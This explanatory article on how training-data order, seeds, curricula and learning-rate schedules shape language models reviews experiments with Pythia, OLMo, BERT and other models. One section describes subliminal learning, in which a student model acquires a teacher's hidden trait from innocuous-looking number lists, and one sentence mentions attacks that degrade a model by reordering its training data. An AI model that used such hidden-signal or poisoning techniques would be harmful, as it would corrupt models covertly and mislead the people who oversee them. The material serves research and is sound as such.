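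Tang, Anand and Paulo reported in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) that the weight-seed models don't differ in initialization. Each has its own random parameters at step 0, but by step 1 it has an exact copy of the original model's parameters. Since these models also share the original's data order, the influence study compared models that shared both initialization and order with models that shared only initialization. The first group predictably varied less, and the comparison can't show whether order matters more than initialization. The data-seed models do share the original's initialization, so they remain a usable test of order, although their shuffles differ from the documented ones.

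The first training step has a learning rate of zero, so it doesn't change the parameters, but Adam still adds that step's gradient to its running averages. The evidence suggests that in the faulty weight-seed models, the software computed this gradient at the random parameters and kept it in the averages after the parameters had changed. The next update then pointed in a noticeably different direction from the original model's, with a cosine similarity of 0.67 where Tang and colleagues expected almost 1. By the end of training, this one gradient and any small numerical differences from the hardware had moved the weight-seed models about as far from the original in parameter space as the data-seed models, which had seen the whole dataset in a different order.

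### A behavioral probe of hidden similarity

Distance between parameters is a poor guide to behavior, but Tang and colleagues had a more revealing test. They were studying subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though nothing in that output is visibly connected to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) described the effect in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They argued that it depends on teacher and student starting with the same parameters, because training the student on the teacher's output then also pulls it toward the teacher in other respects. How well a trait passes between two models could therefore indicate how similar they still are internally.

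The experiment has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of one model, the teacher, to complete sentences like "My favorite animal is the" with a particular animal, such as "dog".
2. Have the teacher continue lists of random numbers, and discard any output that isn't a well-formed list of numbers.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model or a different one, the student, on 10,000 of these lists.
4. Measure the probability that the student gives to "dog" after similar sentence openings, and subtract the probability from a control student that trained on lists from a model without the preference.

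Tang and colleagues ran this on 160-million-parameter Pythia models across many training settings. To vary initialization, they trained new models with new initial parameters but kept the original data order. The table gives the share of students whose preference exceeded that of every control, and how much the probability rose among those students, in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain | 95th percentile of gain |
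|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86.1 |
| Same initialization, different order | 47% | 6.0 | 34.9 |
| Different initialization, same order | 16% | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| Different initialization and order | 19% | 0.8 | 9.4 |

Every row showed more transfer than chance would explain, so transfer requires neither shared initialization nor shared data order. But changing the order cut the median gain from 35.3 points to 6.0. These medians cover only the successful students, so the drop across all students is even steeper. Shared initialization still helped after 143,000 steps on reshuffled text, but shared order helped little on its own.

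The gap between the first two rows seems to reflect how sensitive pretraining is to any disturbance, even one much smaller than a reshuffle, rather than an effect specific to data order. Tang and colleagues also retrained the original model with the same initial parameters, data order and software version, but on 8 graphics processors instead of 32. This changes how the hardware splits up and adds the gradients, which produces tiny rounding differences. Transfer between the retrained model and the original was only about as strong as between two models with different data orders, so by this measure a random reshuffle had about as much effect as rounding error.

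It is less clear what the results imply about the models' internals. van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read grammatical and other information, such as parts of speech and names, from the models' internal activations. This information appeared at similar times in training and was about equally easy to read in models with different seeds. The models seem to learn much the same things, but they may connect them differently in detail, so that an update that gives one model a liking for dogs has little effect on another's.

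Transfer isn't a proper measure of similarity, however. Swapping teacher and student can greatly change its strength, whereas a distance is the same in both directions. Transfer also depends on the stage of training. Between copies of the same saved version, it stayed weak for much of pretraining and then rose sharply, at a time that varied from model to model. Tang and colleagues also designed the experiment to test whether transfer exists, not to rank the rows. The strongest transfer between different models often came after long fine-tuning that also damaged the student's general language ability.

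Other versions of the experiment gave a different ranking. Among OLMo models with about a billion parameters that differed in training corpus instead of data order, a shared initialization gave no advantage. Tang and colleagues also had students write ordinary text and learn from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token. Every student then picked up the teacher's preference for bears, and students trained by a copy of their own base model had no consistent advantage. The differences between shuffles are evidently large enough to weaken a faint signal in numbers, but not a stronger signal in ordinary text.

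### Fine-tuning on small datasets

The effects of the shuffle have less chance to average out in fine-tuning than in pretraining. A pretraining run has many thousands of batches, each with a broad mix of text, while a fine-tuning run may have a few dozen small ones.

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model that predicts missing words, hundreds of times on each of four small language tasks. They varied the data order and the initial parameters of the new output layer separately, and found that the two contributed about equally to the variation in scores. Picking the best of these runs gave substantially better results than earlier papers had reported for the same model.

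Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*, compared the effect of order with the effect of the examples themselves. They drew ten random sets of 100 sentence pairs and fine-tuned a model ten times on each set, with a different seed and shuffle each time. The variance of the 100 resulting scores splits exactly into two parts:

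$$\frac{1}{NG}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(p_{ij}-\bar p)^2 = \frac{1}{NG}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(p_{ij}-\bar p_i)^2 + \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(\bar p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the translation score for set $i$ with shuffle $j$, $\bar p_i$ is the average for set $i$, $\bar p$ is the overall average, and $G$ and $N$ are both 10. The first term on the right is the variation between shuffles of the same examples, and the second is the variation between sets.

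Flores and colleagues did this for three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, translating English into Afrikaans, German and Filipino. The shuffle accounted for 53 to 90 percent of the variance with 100 examples, and for 65 to 94 percent with 500. Even if the choice of examples made no difference, this calculation would attribute only about 91 percent of the variance to the shuffle on average, because averages of ten runs also vary by chance. So for several combinations of model, language and number of examples, the results show no sign that the choice of examples mattered.

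But all the sets came from the same source, so the study doesn't show that order matters more than the choice between good and bad data. A large share of the variance can also be a small amount if the total variance is small. In another part of the study, Llama 3.1's German scores across three randomly chosen training sets had a standard deviation that rounds to zero, with an average of 74.56 out of 100. Flan-T5, a much smaller model, had a standard deviation of 2.5 in Afrikaans, with an average of only 7.28.

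The setup also made large order effects more likely. With batches of 8, a hundred examples make only 13 updates per pass, and the learning rate stayed constant, so the last examples were weighted as heavily as the first. Flores and colleagues stopped each run when its score on separate test sentences got worse, so runs with different shuffles could also differ in length. The seed may have affected other random choices too. The researchers didn't test other learning rates, and they note that larger batches might reduce the effect.

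To see what the shuffle changed, Flores and colleagues followed English–Filipino runs one example at a time. In one run, the word *panalangin*, "prayer", first appeared at step 91, and the model soon began to insert it where it didn't belong. After several more passes over the data, the word appeared wrongly in 253 of 1,012 test translations. In another run with the same examples, the word first appeared at step 14 and the model never developed the problem. The shuffle also affected how much the model drew on its pretraining. Under one shuffle, 42.7 percent of the test translations included a correct Filipino word that wasn't in the training examples, compared with 16.3 percent under another. They looked for a property that made some shuffles better, such as a progression from easy to hard examples, but found no strong evidence for one.

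In all these experiments, differences between runs showed up in the score, but models with similar scores can also behave differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another, varying the data order and the initial output layer. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. The researchers then tested them on sentence pairs that a model gets wrong if it only checks for shared words. For example, "The judge thanked the student" doesn't imply "The student thanked the judge". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent. The standard test couldn't distinguish models that had learned quite different rules, because those rules gave the right answer on most of its sentences.

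### When a run becomes committed

Kwok and colleagues mixed the parameters of two finished networks to see whether both had settled in the same low region of the loss. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two networks, the test computes the loss along the straight line between them and looks for a barrier:

$$\text{barrier} = \max_{0\le\alpha\le 1} L\big((1-\alpha)\theta_1 + \alpha\theta_2\big) - \tfrac12\big(L(\theta_1)+L(\theta_2)\big).$$

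If the barrier is close to zero, the networks count as lying in the same region and have what researchers call linear mode connectivity.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues used this to test the effect of data order in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020). They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, copied it, and finished training both copies with different shuffles and different random alterations of the images. The finished networks usually had a barrier between them if the copies were made at the very start, but the barrier disappeared if they were made late enough. For standard networks on CIFAR-10, late enough meant no more than about 3 percent of the way through training. For larger networks on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, it meant roughly a fifth of the way. After that point, a different shuffle led to different parameters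 in the same low-error region.

Differences other than the shuffle can also separate the copies early on. Kwok and colleagues got the same effect by changing a single parameter, and rounding alone apparently made the retrained Pythia model diverge from the original.

In fine-tuned BERT models, a barrier between two networks often corresponds to a real difference in behavior, though it doesn't prove one. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that such models fall into clusters, with clear barriers between clusters but none within them. The clusters matched different ways of handling unfamiliar sentences. Models in one cluster, for instance, largely ignored word order. Starting from the same pretrained model therefore doesn't guarantee that all shuffles will lead to the same region.

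A little evidence from large language models suggests the opposite. Merging two midtraining runs of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 produced a model that did better on math than either run, which would be unlikely if a high barrier separated them. The model had probably settled into one region by the end of pretraining, at least for the kind of data it saw in midtraining.

### How few large runs there are

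Nearly all of the evidence on pretraining comes from models with fewer than half a billion parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million because of the cost, and developers of the largest models have little reason to pay for the same run twice. The paper cites one larger set by another group, ten 7-billion-parameter models trained with different seeds on 210 billion tokens each. That is about one twenty-eighth of the data used to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and the models' intermediate versions aren't public.

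Among the small models, agreement between seeds recovers faster as size increases, which suggests that large models might differ less from one shuffle to the next. But runs failed only at the largest of these sizes. In small models like these, a random reshuffle usually leaves average scores, the broad course of learning and predictions of common words nearly unchanged. It can change answers to individual questions, predictions of rare words and the effects of later fine-tuning, and in small fine-tuning runs it can change which rule the model learns. A developer who trains a large model once can't tell from its test scores which of its other behaviors would have appeared with a different seed.

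## Does sorting the data by difficulty or quality produce a better model?

Comparisons between random shuffles don't show what would happen if a developer sorted the text. The usual proposal is a curriculum that moves from easy to hard text, or from low-quality to high-quality text.

In 1993 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman reported that a small network learned an artificial grammar only if it "started small", either with simple sentences or with a limited memory. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues named the easy-first approach curriculum learning in 2009 and reported faster learning on small vision and language tasks. In *When Do Curricula Work?* (2021), Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur tried thousands of orderings on standard image datasets and found that random order did about as well as easy-first or hard-first, except when training time was short or the labels contained errors. But image classifiers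 usually train on each picture many times, so this result may not hold for language model pretraining.

### Building a curriculum

A curriculum needs a score for each example, an ordering by that score, and a pacing rule that sets how quickly training moves from low scores to high ones. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, compared many combinations of the three by training more than 200 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of English web text.

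They started with 15 measures of difficulty, dropped those that closely tracked one another, and kept six:

- compression ratio, which measures how redundant a text is
- lexical diversity, or how varied its vocabulary is
- readability, by the Flesch formula
- length in tokens
- the average number of tokens per word
- perplexity, or how badly another language model predicts the text

Scoring 10 billion tokens by any one of these cost less than two dollars.

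The simplest pacing rule is to go through the sorted text from start to finish. Zhang and colleagues also split a larger pool of text into $N$ groups of equal size, from the easiest ($i=1$) to the hardest ($i=N$), and drew from each group in turn. With a total budget of $T$ tokens, two of their rules take the following amounts from group $i$:

$$\text{linear: } t_i = \frac{T}{N}, \qquad \text{quadratic: } t_i = T\,\frac{(i+1)^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}(j+1)^2}.$$

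With ten groups, linear pacing takes 10 percent of its text from each. Quadratic pacing takes 24 percent from the hardest group and less than 1 percent from the easiest, and a third rule, inverse quadratic pacing, does roughly the reverse. Both quadratic rules change the mix of data as well as its order, so a gain over random sampling could come from either change. Like linear pacing, interleaving keeps the proportions of a random sample. The model goes through all ten groups from easy to hard ten times, using a tenth of the budget each time.

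### Is it the order or the selection?

Strict sorting helped mostly early in training. For five of the six scores, half-billion-parameter models did better than a shuffled baseline over roughly the first 4 billion tokens of a 10-billion-token run, but most of that lead was gone by the end. Lexical diversity was among the scores that kept a lead throughout, and its best result was 1.8 percent above the baseline's. Sorting by perplexity started well and then declined. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the text with the highest perplexity is often just noisy.

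When a sorted run peaks early, it has not yet reached the hardest text. Its high score may therefore come from skipping bad examples rather than from the order. To check, Zhang and colleagues took three such runs, collected the text each had used up to its peak, shuffled it, and trained new models on it. These models beat the ordinary shuffled baseline, so leaving out the hardest text helped by itself. The original runs, which saw the same text in sorted order, did better still.

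This control is the study's most direct evidence that order matters, because both models in each pair trained on the same examples. The size of the effect is hard to judge because the comparison appears only as curves. Zhang and colleagues also chose each peak as the highest point of its run, which gives the sorted models some advantage from luck. None of the three runs used quadratic pacing, so the gains from that rule have no such control.

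In another experiment, the sorted and shuffled models both trained on a further 10 billion tokens in shuffled order. Continuing from the best version of the lexical-diversity run produced a score 3.5 percent above the baseline's, and continuing from its last version produced one 2.6 percent above. The 2.6 percent gain is more informative about order because it compares models trained on the same 20 billion tokens, whereas the model that continued from the best version had skipped some of the hardest text. A 3-billion-parameter model that continued from its last version gained 2.0 percent.

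These averages cover eight benchmarks, some of which measure little in models this small. When Zhang and colleagues checked that two kinds of hardware gave the same results, their half-billion-parameter models scored 19 percent on ARC Challenge and 18 percent on OpenBookQA, where guessing gives about 25 percent, and 49 percent on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50 percent. However, they trained six of the stronger settings and the baseline three times each, and the advantage held on average.

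### The learning rate at the end of a curriculum

A curriculum can also sort text by quality, with the best last. Earlier results were puzzling. One study found a gain of 0.6 percent from putting the best text last and 0.5 percent from putting it first. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, argue that the learning rate schedule had hidden the benefit of putting the best text last.

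They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of web text that had already passed a quality filter. They sorted the documents by a small classifier's estimate of how closely each one resembles instruction data and popular answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Every run used the same examples. The table gives the average score on eight benchmarks, in percent.

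| Learning rate | Shuffled | Best text last | Best text first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 47.80 | 49.37 | 45.79 |
| Cosine decay over the whole run | 49.13 | 49.73 | 47.63 |
| Constant, then decay near the end | 50.56 | 50.34 | not given |
| Constant, with the last six saved versions averaged | 49.94 | 50.95 | not given |

Putting the best text last raised the average score by 1.57 points at a constant learning rate and by 0.60 under cosine decay, but lowered it by 0.22 when the rate decayed near the end of training. Putting the best text first lowered it under both schedules with available scores, though by less under decay. Deliberately harmful orders can do more damage. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker can degrade a model by changing only the order of its training data.

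Luo and colleagues explain the pattern with the update rule. The learning rate multiplies the gradient, so it acts as a weight on whatever examples the model sees at that moment. Each gradient combines a useful signal with noise from the particular batch. A falling learning rate suppresses the noise, which is why developers use it, but it shrinks the signal as well. The cosine schedule in these experiments follows

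$$\eta(t) = \eta_0\left(\frac{1+\alpha}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right),$$

where $\eta_0$ is the peak rate, $T$ is now the number of steps, and $\alpha$ is the final rate as a fraction of the peak, here 1/300. Over the last tenth of training, the average rate works out to about 1 percent of the peak. In a sorted run, that is when the model sees the best tenth of its text. If the decay covers only the last 18 percent of the run, in the shape that Luo and colleagues used, the same text gets about 16 percent of the peak rate.

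They also found that the advantage of sorting in validation loss, which is loss on text kept out of training, shrank as the learning rate decayed for longer or to a lower final value. But the validation text consisted of the documents with the highest quality scores, so some of the advantage may come from the sorted run having just trained on similar text. When they sorted by a different quality score, PreSelect, and let the rate decay near the end, the sorted model finished with a higher validation loss than the shuffled one.

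The benchmark scores don't have this problem, but they are noisier. Sorting helped more under cosine decay than with decay near the end, although cosine decay gives the best text far less weight. The 1.57-point gain at a constant learning rate came entirely from the two parts of ARC, a set of school science questions, where scores rose by 9.0 and 5.6 points. The average score on the other six benchmarks fell slightly. The classifier used for sorting favors explanatory text, so a real gain on science questions is plausible.

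Learning-rate decay can't explain every disappointing curriculum. Zhang and colleagues describe their learning rate as fixed, yet their curricula still lost most of their lead by the end of training. Luo and colleagues, however, list that study among those that used cosine schedules. One possible reason for the lost lead is that Zhang and colleagues sorted by difficulty, which can put bad text last.

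Their fixed learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁴, was also low. In a separate test with half-billion-parameter models, Luo and colleagues raised the peak rate from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻³, and the score of the model trained on shuffled data rose from 38.75 to 45.13. At both rates, sorting the data, either fully or within three successive blocks, changed the score by less than half a point. Sorting within blocks, which resembles interleaving, was the best order at the low rate and the worst at the high one.

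### Why a shorter decay can be better

Luo and colleagues also analyze a small model with two parameters. The first has a correct value of 0. The best of $M$ examples pulls it toward 0, the worst toward nearly $L$, and the rest toward evenly spaced values in between. The second parameter receives only noise. Suppose the examples arrive from worst to best at a constant rate, and then the rate decays as $1/k$ over the last $T_0$ steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected loss is

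$$L^2\left[\left(\frac{T_0}{M}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{T_0}\right].$$

This is the same $1/k$ decay that made order irrelevant in the earlier one-parameter example. It makes the final parameters nearly an even average of the values that the last $T_0$ examples pull them toward. A longer decay averages out more noise, which reduces the second term, but it also includes worse examples, which increases the first. With a million examples, decay over the last 10 percent of the run gives about $0.01L^2$, while decay over the last 1 percent gives about $0.0002L^2$.

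In this small model, the best examples define the right answer, so a developer could do equally well by training only on the best 1 percent. Sorting has a similar but milder effect there because later examples overwrite earlier ones. Real text differs because poor documents may contain facts that good ones lack. Comparing the sorted run with one that repeats only the best-scoring text would be a natural test, but the main experiments don't include it.

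### Milder decay and averaged versions

The first remedy is to reduce the learning rate less during training. The best final rate was close to zero for shuffled text and about a third of the peak rate for sorted text. When each model used its best final rate, the model trained on sorted text did better.

The other remedy is to keep the learning rate high and average the parameters of several versions saved near the end of the run. Noise that pushed those versions in different directions partly cancels. Averaging also gives the latest text less weight, though less drastically than decay does. If $M_1,\dots,M_6$ now stand for the six saved versions and $u_j$ for the total change between version $j-1$ and version $j$, then

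$$\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} M_i = M_1 + \frac{5}{6}u_2 + \frac{4}{6}u_3 + \frac{3}{6}u_4 + \frac{2}{6}u_5 + \frac{1}{6}u_6.$$

The last stretch of training keeps a sixth of its effect, whereas the standard decay ends at a three-hundredth of the peak learning rate. Luo and colleagues also tried averaging with weights that imitate a steep decay. With sorted text, this scored 50.68, compared with 50.94 for the plain average. The difference is tiny but in the expected direction.

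Combining sorted text, milder learning-rate decay and averaging of saved versions of the model improved the average benchmark score by 1.64 percent over shuffled text with standard decay, according to the paper's abstract. The two recipes differ in learning rate and averaging as well as order, so the improvement can't be attributed to order alone. The last row of the table isolates the effect of order better, because the examples, learning rate and averaging method are the same. In that comparison, sorting adds 1.01 points. The sorted recipe scores 0.39 points higher than the best conventional recipe, which uses shuffled text with decay near the end.

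The best recipe also depended on the text and the score used to sort it. On web text that hadn't gone through a quality classifier, sorting and averaging worked better with no decay (47.06) than with milder decay (46.42). With PreSelect scores, the best sorted model reached 49.51, while shuffling with standard decay reached 50.56 on what appears to be the same text.

One result doesn't fit the simple explanation well. Luo and colleagues trained models on 29 billion tokens of ordinary web text and then 5 billion tokens of better text, a small version of midtraining. With a constant learning rate and averaging, sorting within both phases raised the score from 47.71 to 48.69. Sorting only the better text, where one might expect most of the benefit, lowered it to 47.45. They suggest that sorting the first phase puts its worst documents early enough for the model to forget them.

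### Do sorted runs learn in a different way?

Sorting the data could change the stages of learning a model goes through, or it could change only the text the model sees during each stage. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (January 2026) examines this in Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens. It sorts by three scores based on the words in each example: the average age at which people learn them, how common they are on average, and how varied the verbs are. The verb score is the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs.

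To find the stages, the paper uses the same kind of five-state statistical model that van der Wal and colleagues had applied to different seeds. Models trained on each order passed through the same sequence of states but spent different amounts of time in them. For example, sorting by word frequency kept models longer in the second state, while the other two sorts kept them longer in the third. The paper fitted the statistical model only to the smallest language models, which have 14 million parameters. It also fitted one set of states to all the orders together, so a statistical model with more states might still find one that only a single order produces.

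The orders differed more in the stability of training. One measure is the gradient noise scale,

$$\mathcal{B} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{\lVert G\rVert^2},$$

where $G$ is the average gradient and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of individual gradients around it. A high value means that separate batches pull the parameters in very different directions. Shuffled text tended to give higher values in models with 14 to 70 million parameters. In shuffled models up to 160 million parameters, the output layer also came to depend heavily on a few directions late in training, a sign that it had run out of capacity, and loss got worse at about the same time. Sorted models largely avoided this. At 410 million parameters the differences had narrowed, and a comparison of shuffling with the verb sort at 1 billion also found only small ones.

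When a 31-million-parameter model saw the most varied verbs first instead of last, it lost the late accuracy advantage. Even seeing them last did not help with everything. On a test of grammatical questions with a missing object, the smallest model scored 54.6 percent with the verb sort and 42.4 percent with shuffled text, but at 410 million parameters the shuffled model was slightly ahead, 83.7 to 82.2. Sorting by word frequency was much worse than shuffling on phrases such as "at most", with accuracy of 43.8 percent compared with 75.5 at 70 million parameters.

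The scores often measure something other than what people would call difficulty. The low end of all three contains a lot of computer code and markup. The high end of the verb score includes Spanish vocabulary lists, because their verbs are so varied, and one example at the top of the frequency score is just the letter A repeated. Sorting the examples also sorted their sources, so the results can't show whether difficulty itself made training more stable.

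### Does the best order depend on the model and the task?

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough that researchers can try many orders. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 20,000 math problems and sorted them by ten scores, in both directions for each. They fine-tuned three models, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested each on 512 problems from each of five benchmarks.

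No order was best for every model and task. Llama scored 70.9 percent on GSM8K's school arithmetic when it trained on the problems with the most reasoning steps first, compared with 60.4 for the opposite order and 62.5 for shuffling. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, Gemma scored 25.8 percent with the fewest steps first, compared with 19.5 for the opposite order and 21.7 for shuffling. Jia and colleagues conclude that the best order depends jointly on the model's ability and the task's difficulty.

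The experiment is stronger evidence that no order is best everywhere than it is for any rule for choosing an order. Each score is based on 512 problems, which gives it a standard error of about 2 points. The choice of shuffle adds further variation, which can be large in fine-tuning. Jia and colleagues compare all the curricula for a given model with the same shuffled scores, so one unusual shuffled run would distort every comparison. Mistral's results suggest this may have happened, since 18 of its 20 sorted versions beat the shuffled one on ASDiv, a set of simple word problems, but none did on MATH.

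A coarser version of the same curricula gives another reason for doubt. Jia and colleagues split the problems into three levels of difficulty, shuffled them within each level, and again trained in both directions. This should roughly preserve the effect of a good order, but for Llama on GSM8K the results changed substantially. Strict sorting by symbol complexity gave almost identical scores in the two directions, 64.95 and 64.85, while sorting into three levels gave 67.97 and 58.40. Llama still scored higher when long solutions came first, but the gap on GSM8K fell from 10.6 points to 5.7.

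"Easy first" also means different things under different scores. When Jia and colleagues sort by the model's confidence, their "reverse" order starts with the problems the model is most confident about, which most people would call easy. A count of how often forward or reverse order wins therefore mixes easy-first and hard-first training. They also kept the version of each model with the lowest validation loss, which need not be the last. If that version came from the first of the three passes over the data, the model had not yet seen the problems at the end of the sort, and the effects of selection and order would again be mixed.

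## Do data seen near the end of pretraining count for more?

Good mathematics, code and question-answer data are scarce. The best-filtered part of FineMath, a public collection of mathematical web pages, has about 10 billion tokens, less than 0.2 percent of the number used in Olmo 3's pretraining. If a developer spread it evenly over such a run, each batch would contain very little of it, and most of it would come long before the end. Saving it for midtraining leaves little later training that could weaken its effects. This also lets a team pretrain once and then try several midtraining mixes on copies of the same model. In some experiments, developers also use this phase for documents meant to shape a model's values.

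A model may improve during midtraining simply because the new data are good. The same data might have helped as much, or more, at another time.

### Adding good data late

In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on practice problems from the math benchmarks GSM8K and MATH at the end of pretraining, as the learning rate fell to zero. The 8-billion-parameter model improved a lot on these tests, but the 405-billion-parameter model's gain was negligible. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, attribute the difference to the learning-rate schedule. The larger model's learning rate fell from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 0 over the last 40 million tokens. At 16 million tokens per batch, that is about three tiny steps. The larger model may also have had less to learn from such problems.

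Feng and colleagues, also in 2024, split pretraining into a phase of ordinary text followed by a phase with a better blend of data, and varied when they switched. According to Bergsma and colleagues, the results were best when the better blend took up the last 40 percent of training. But switching earlier also gives the model more of the better blend, so amount and timing changed together.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, tested the effect of adding instruction data late in pretraining. While developing Index-1.9B, a small Chinese and English model, at the video company Bilibili, they took one partly trained model and trained two copies for 50,000 steps each as the learning rate decayed. The only difference was that one copy's data included 7 percent instruction data. That copy scored 51.21 percent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with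 43.75 for the other. It also scored higher on GSM8K, 28.89 compared with 12.81, but lower on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings to short passages, 57.80 compared with 63.21. The experiment didn't test whether late was the best time to add the instruction data, because neither copy had seen it earlier.

Benchmark scores can jump without any change in the data. While training Index-1.9B at a constant learning rate on an unchanged mix, Li and colleagues saw its MMLU score rise from about 26 to 33 between 1 trillion and 1.2 trillion tokens, and they couldn't explain why. If they had changed the data at that point, they would probably have attributed the rise to the new data.

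In another experiment, Li and colleagues compared a cosine learning-rate schedule with one that holds the rate constant until it decays near the end, known as warmup-stable-decay. For each schedule, they trained one model on the same mix throughout and one with a higher share of curated data over the last 10 percent of training. The model trained with warmup-stable-decay and extra curated data had the best average score, 38.10, on six multiple-choice tests where guessing gives about 25. Under the cosine schedule, the extra curated data slightly lowered the score.

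Li and colleagues suspect that a model needs time to adapt to new data, and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too low for this. This fits Luo and colleagues' argument that learning rate decay wastes the best examples. But the evidence is thin. Li and colleagues report no repeat runs, so the slight drop could be chance, and they increased the amount of curated data instead of changing when a fixed amount appeared.

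### Testing a finished model on its own training data

To separate timing from amount, researchers have to move the same examples. Bergsma and colleagues did this with the help of what they call a training re-evaluation curve. They train a model on well-shuffled text, keep a record of the batches $B_1,\dots,B_T$, and then compute the finished model's loss on each one:

$$L_{\mathrm{re}}(t) = L(B_t;\theta_T).$$

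Because the data are shuffled, the batches are about equally hard on average, so the curve would be flat if the model retained them all equally well. But the model does about as badly on early batches as on text it has never seen, and the curve dips somewhere later. Bergsma and colleagues proposed placing good data where the curve is lowest.

They tested this by training models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens of text, including 5 billion from a blend rich in source code. They trained ten models, each with the code blend in a different tenth of the run, and repeated the experiment under three learning rate schedules. Under every schedule, the model that received the code blend where the curve was lowest had the lowest loss on held-out text from that blend. This placement also did better than mixing the code blend evenly through the run.

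In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70 percent of training. The code blend worked best before the drop, where the re-evaluation curve reached its lowest point, even though loss on new batches fell quickly after the drop. A quick fall in that loss therefore doesn't necessarily show where to place the best data.

The curve is useful for comparing positions within one schedule, but much less useful for choosing between schedules. Bergsma and colleagues found that two schedules with similarly low curves can produce models with different validation losses.

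### How AdamW averages its updates

The position of the dip depends mainly on weight decay and the learning rate. At each step, AdamW shrinks the parameters slightly and then adds a new update:

$$\theta_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} - \eta\,u_t,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight decay and $u_t$ is the averaged and rescaled gradient. If $\alpha = \eta\lambda$ and $x_t = -u_t/\lambda$, this becomes

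$$\theta_t = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{t-1} + \alpha\,x_t.$$

Wang and Aitchison pointed out in 2024 that this is the formula for an exponential moving average, so the parameters are a running average of past updates. At a constant learning rate, the update from step $i$ has a weight of $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{T-i}$ in the final parameters, or roughly $\alpha e^{-\alpha(T-i)}$. This weight falls to 37 percent of its initial value after $1/\alpha = 1/(\eta\lambda)$ further steps, which is the averaging timescale.

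If the learning rate is 5 × 10⁻⁴ and the weight decay is 0.1, their product is 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the timescale is its inverse, 20,000 steps. An update made 20,000 steps before the end keeps 37 percent of its original weight, and one made 100,000 steps before the end keeps 0.7 percent. If this decay were the only factor, the latest data would always count most.

A changing learning rate complicates this, because it also sets how much weight an update gets in the first place:

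$$c_i = \eta_i\lambda\prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda).$$

The table shows this formula's results for the last 10,000 steps of a run with the same settings. In one column the learning rate stays at 5 × 10⁻⁴, and in the other it falls linearly to 1 × 10⁻⁵.

| Step within the last 10,000 | Weight at a constant rate (× 10⁻⁵) | Weight under decay (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 5,000 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
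| 9,000 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 0.1 |

Later updates weigh more when the learning rate is constant, but earlier ones weigh more when it decays. Under decay, the first update in this stretch ends up with nearly 40 times the weight of the last, so the very end of pretraining is often a poor place for good data. If the learning rate suddenly drops to a hundredth of its value, the weight of new updates does too.

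These weights don't fully explain the curve. By the end of training, the parameters have moved far from where the optimizer computed an early gradient, so the early update may no longer help with the batch it came from. Bergsma and colleagues allow for this with a factor that depends on $\hat t$, the fraction of training completed. After rescaling, they predict the curve as

$$\hat L_{\mathrm{re}}(\hat t) = 1 - c(\hat t)^{1/2}\,\hat t^{\,m}.$$

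A larger $m$ means early updates lose their effect more completely. They fitted a rule for $m$ on models with 111 million parameters, and for models with up to 3.3 billion, the predicted curves had a correlation of about 0.98 with the measured ones. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or batch size left the shape nearly the same, as long as the timescale remained the same fraction of the run. Turning off momentum, which has a much shorter timescale, made little difference.

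In a larger test, Bergsma and colleagues started with a 3.9-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 900 billion tokens, with the learning rate lowered to zero by the end. They trained it on 18 billion more, inserting 1.3 billion tokens of math-rich text either halfway through or at the end. Inserting it halfway worked better at all three peak learning rates they tried. The differences were small, and at the highest rate even the halfway placement left the model worse on mathematical text than it had been before the extra training.

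### The same mathematics under different learning rates

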